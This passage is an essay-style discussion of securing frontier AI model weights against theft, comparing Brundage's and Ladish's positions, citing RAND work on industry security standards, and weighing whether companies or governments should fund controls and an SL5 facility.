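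This is a strong argument for Brundage's main proposal, to concentrate on protecting the weights. Almost nobody, even inside the company, needs direct access to the file. Researchers can ask a model questions and adjust it through controlled interfaces while the weights stay where they are. He compares the weights to the private keys that underpin secure websites, which would be worth billions to a thief but which a few organisations manage to use every day without losing. The comparison is a bit optimistic, because a key is tiny and can sit inside one special device, while a frontier model has to run on large numbers of chips. Still, locking up a file that few people handle should slow a company much less than stopping its researchers from talking.

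Brundage and Ladish disagree less than their titles suggest. Brundage says that weight security is possible and sometimes worth the cost, Ladish says that companies won't pay for enough of it by themselves, and both can be right. Events since Ladish's talk mostly support him, because outsiders still rate the leading companies at about SL3.

#### Who should pay

Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. They bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends more than its rivals falls behind. A public subsidy helps with the first problem. The second needs a requirement that applies to all the leading companies at once, so that none of them gains an advantage by spending less.

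Such requirements have precedents. A separate RAND study looked at security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, where government agencies and industry groups enforce common standards because they believe market forces alone wouldn't produce enough protection. Rules for AI would have to adapt faster than most of these because a model's dangerous period passes so quickly.

Developers could reasonably pay for the controls that protect their own business, such as vetting staff, watching for intruders and limiting outbound data, since their customers and shareholders benefit directly. Governments have a better case for funding things every company can use. Brundage suggests chips that keep weights encrypted outside the processor, and well-tested designs for secure interfaces. Ladish adds that only a government can test a company's defences properly, since intelligence agencies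 have better attackers than any consultancy and can legally try things private testers can't.

Governments should probably also fund the first SL5 facility, because most of its benefit would go to people who never use the model. Ladish worries that this could leave a government with sole control of one of the most powerful technologies ever made. That danger would be smaller if several companies shared the facility and there were limits on what its public owner could do with their models, but the companies' secrets would then all depend on the same defenses.
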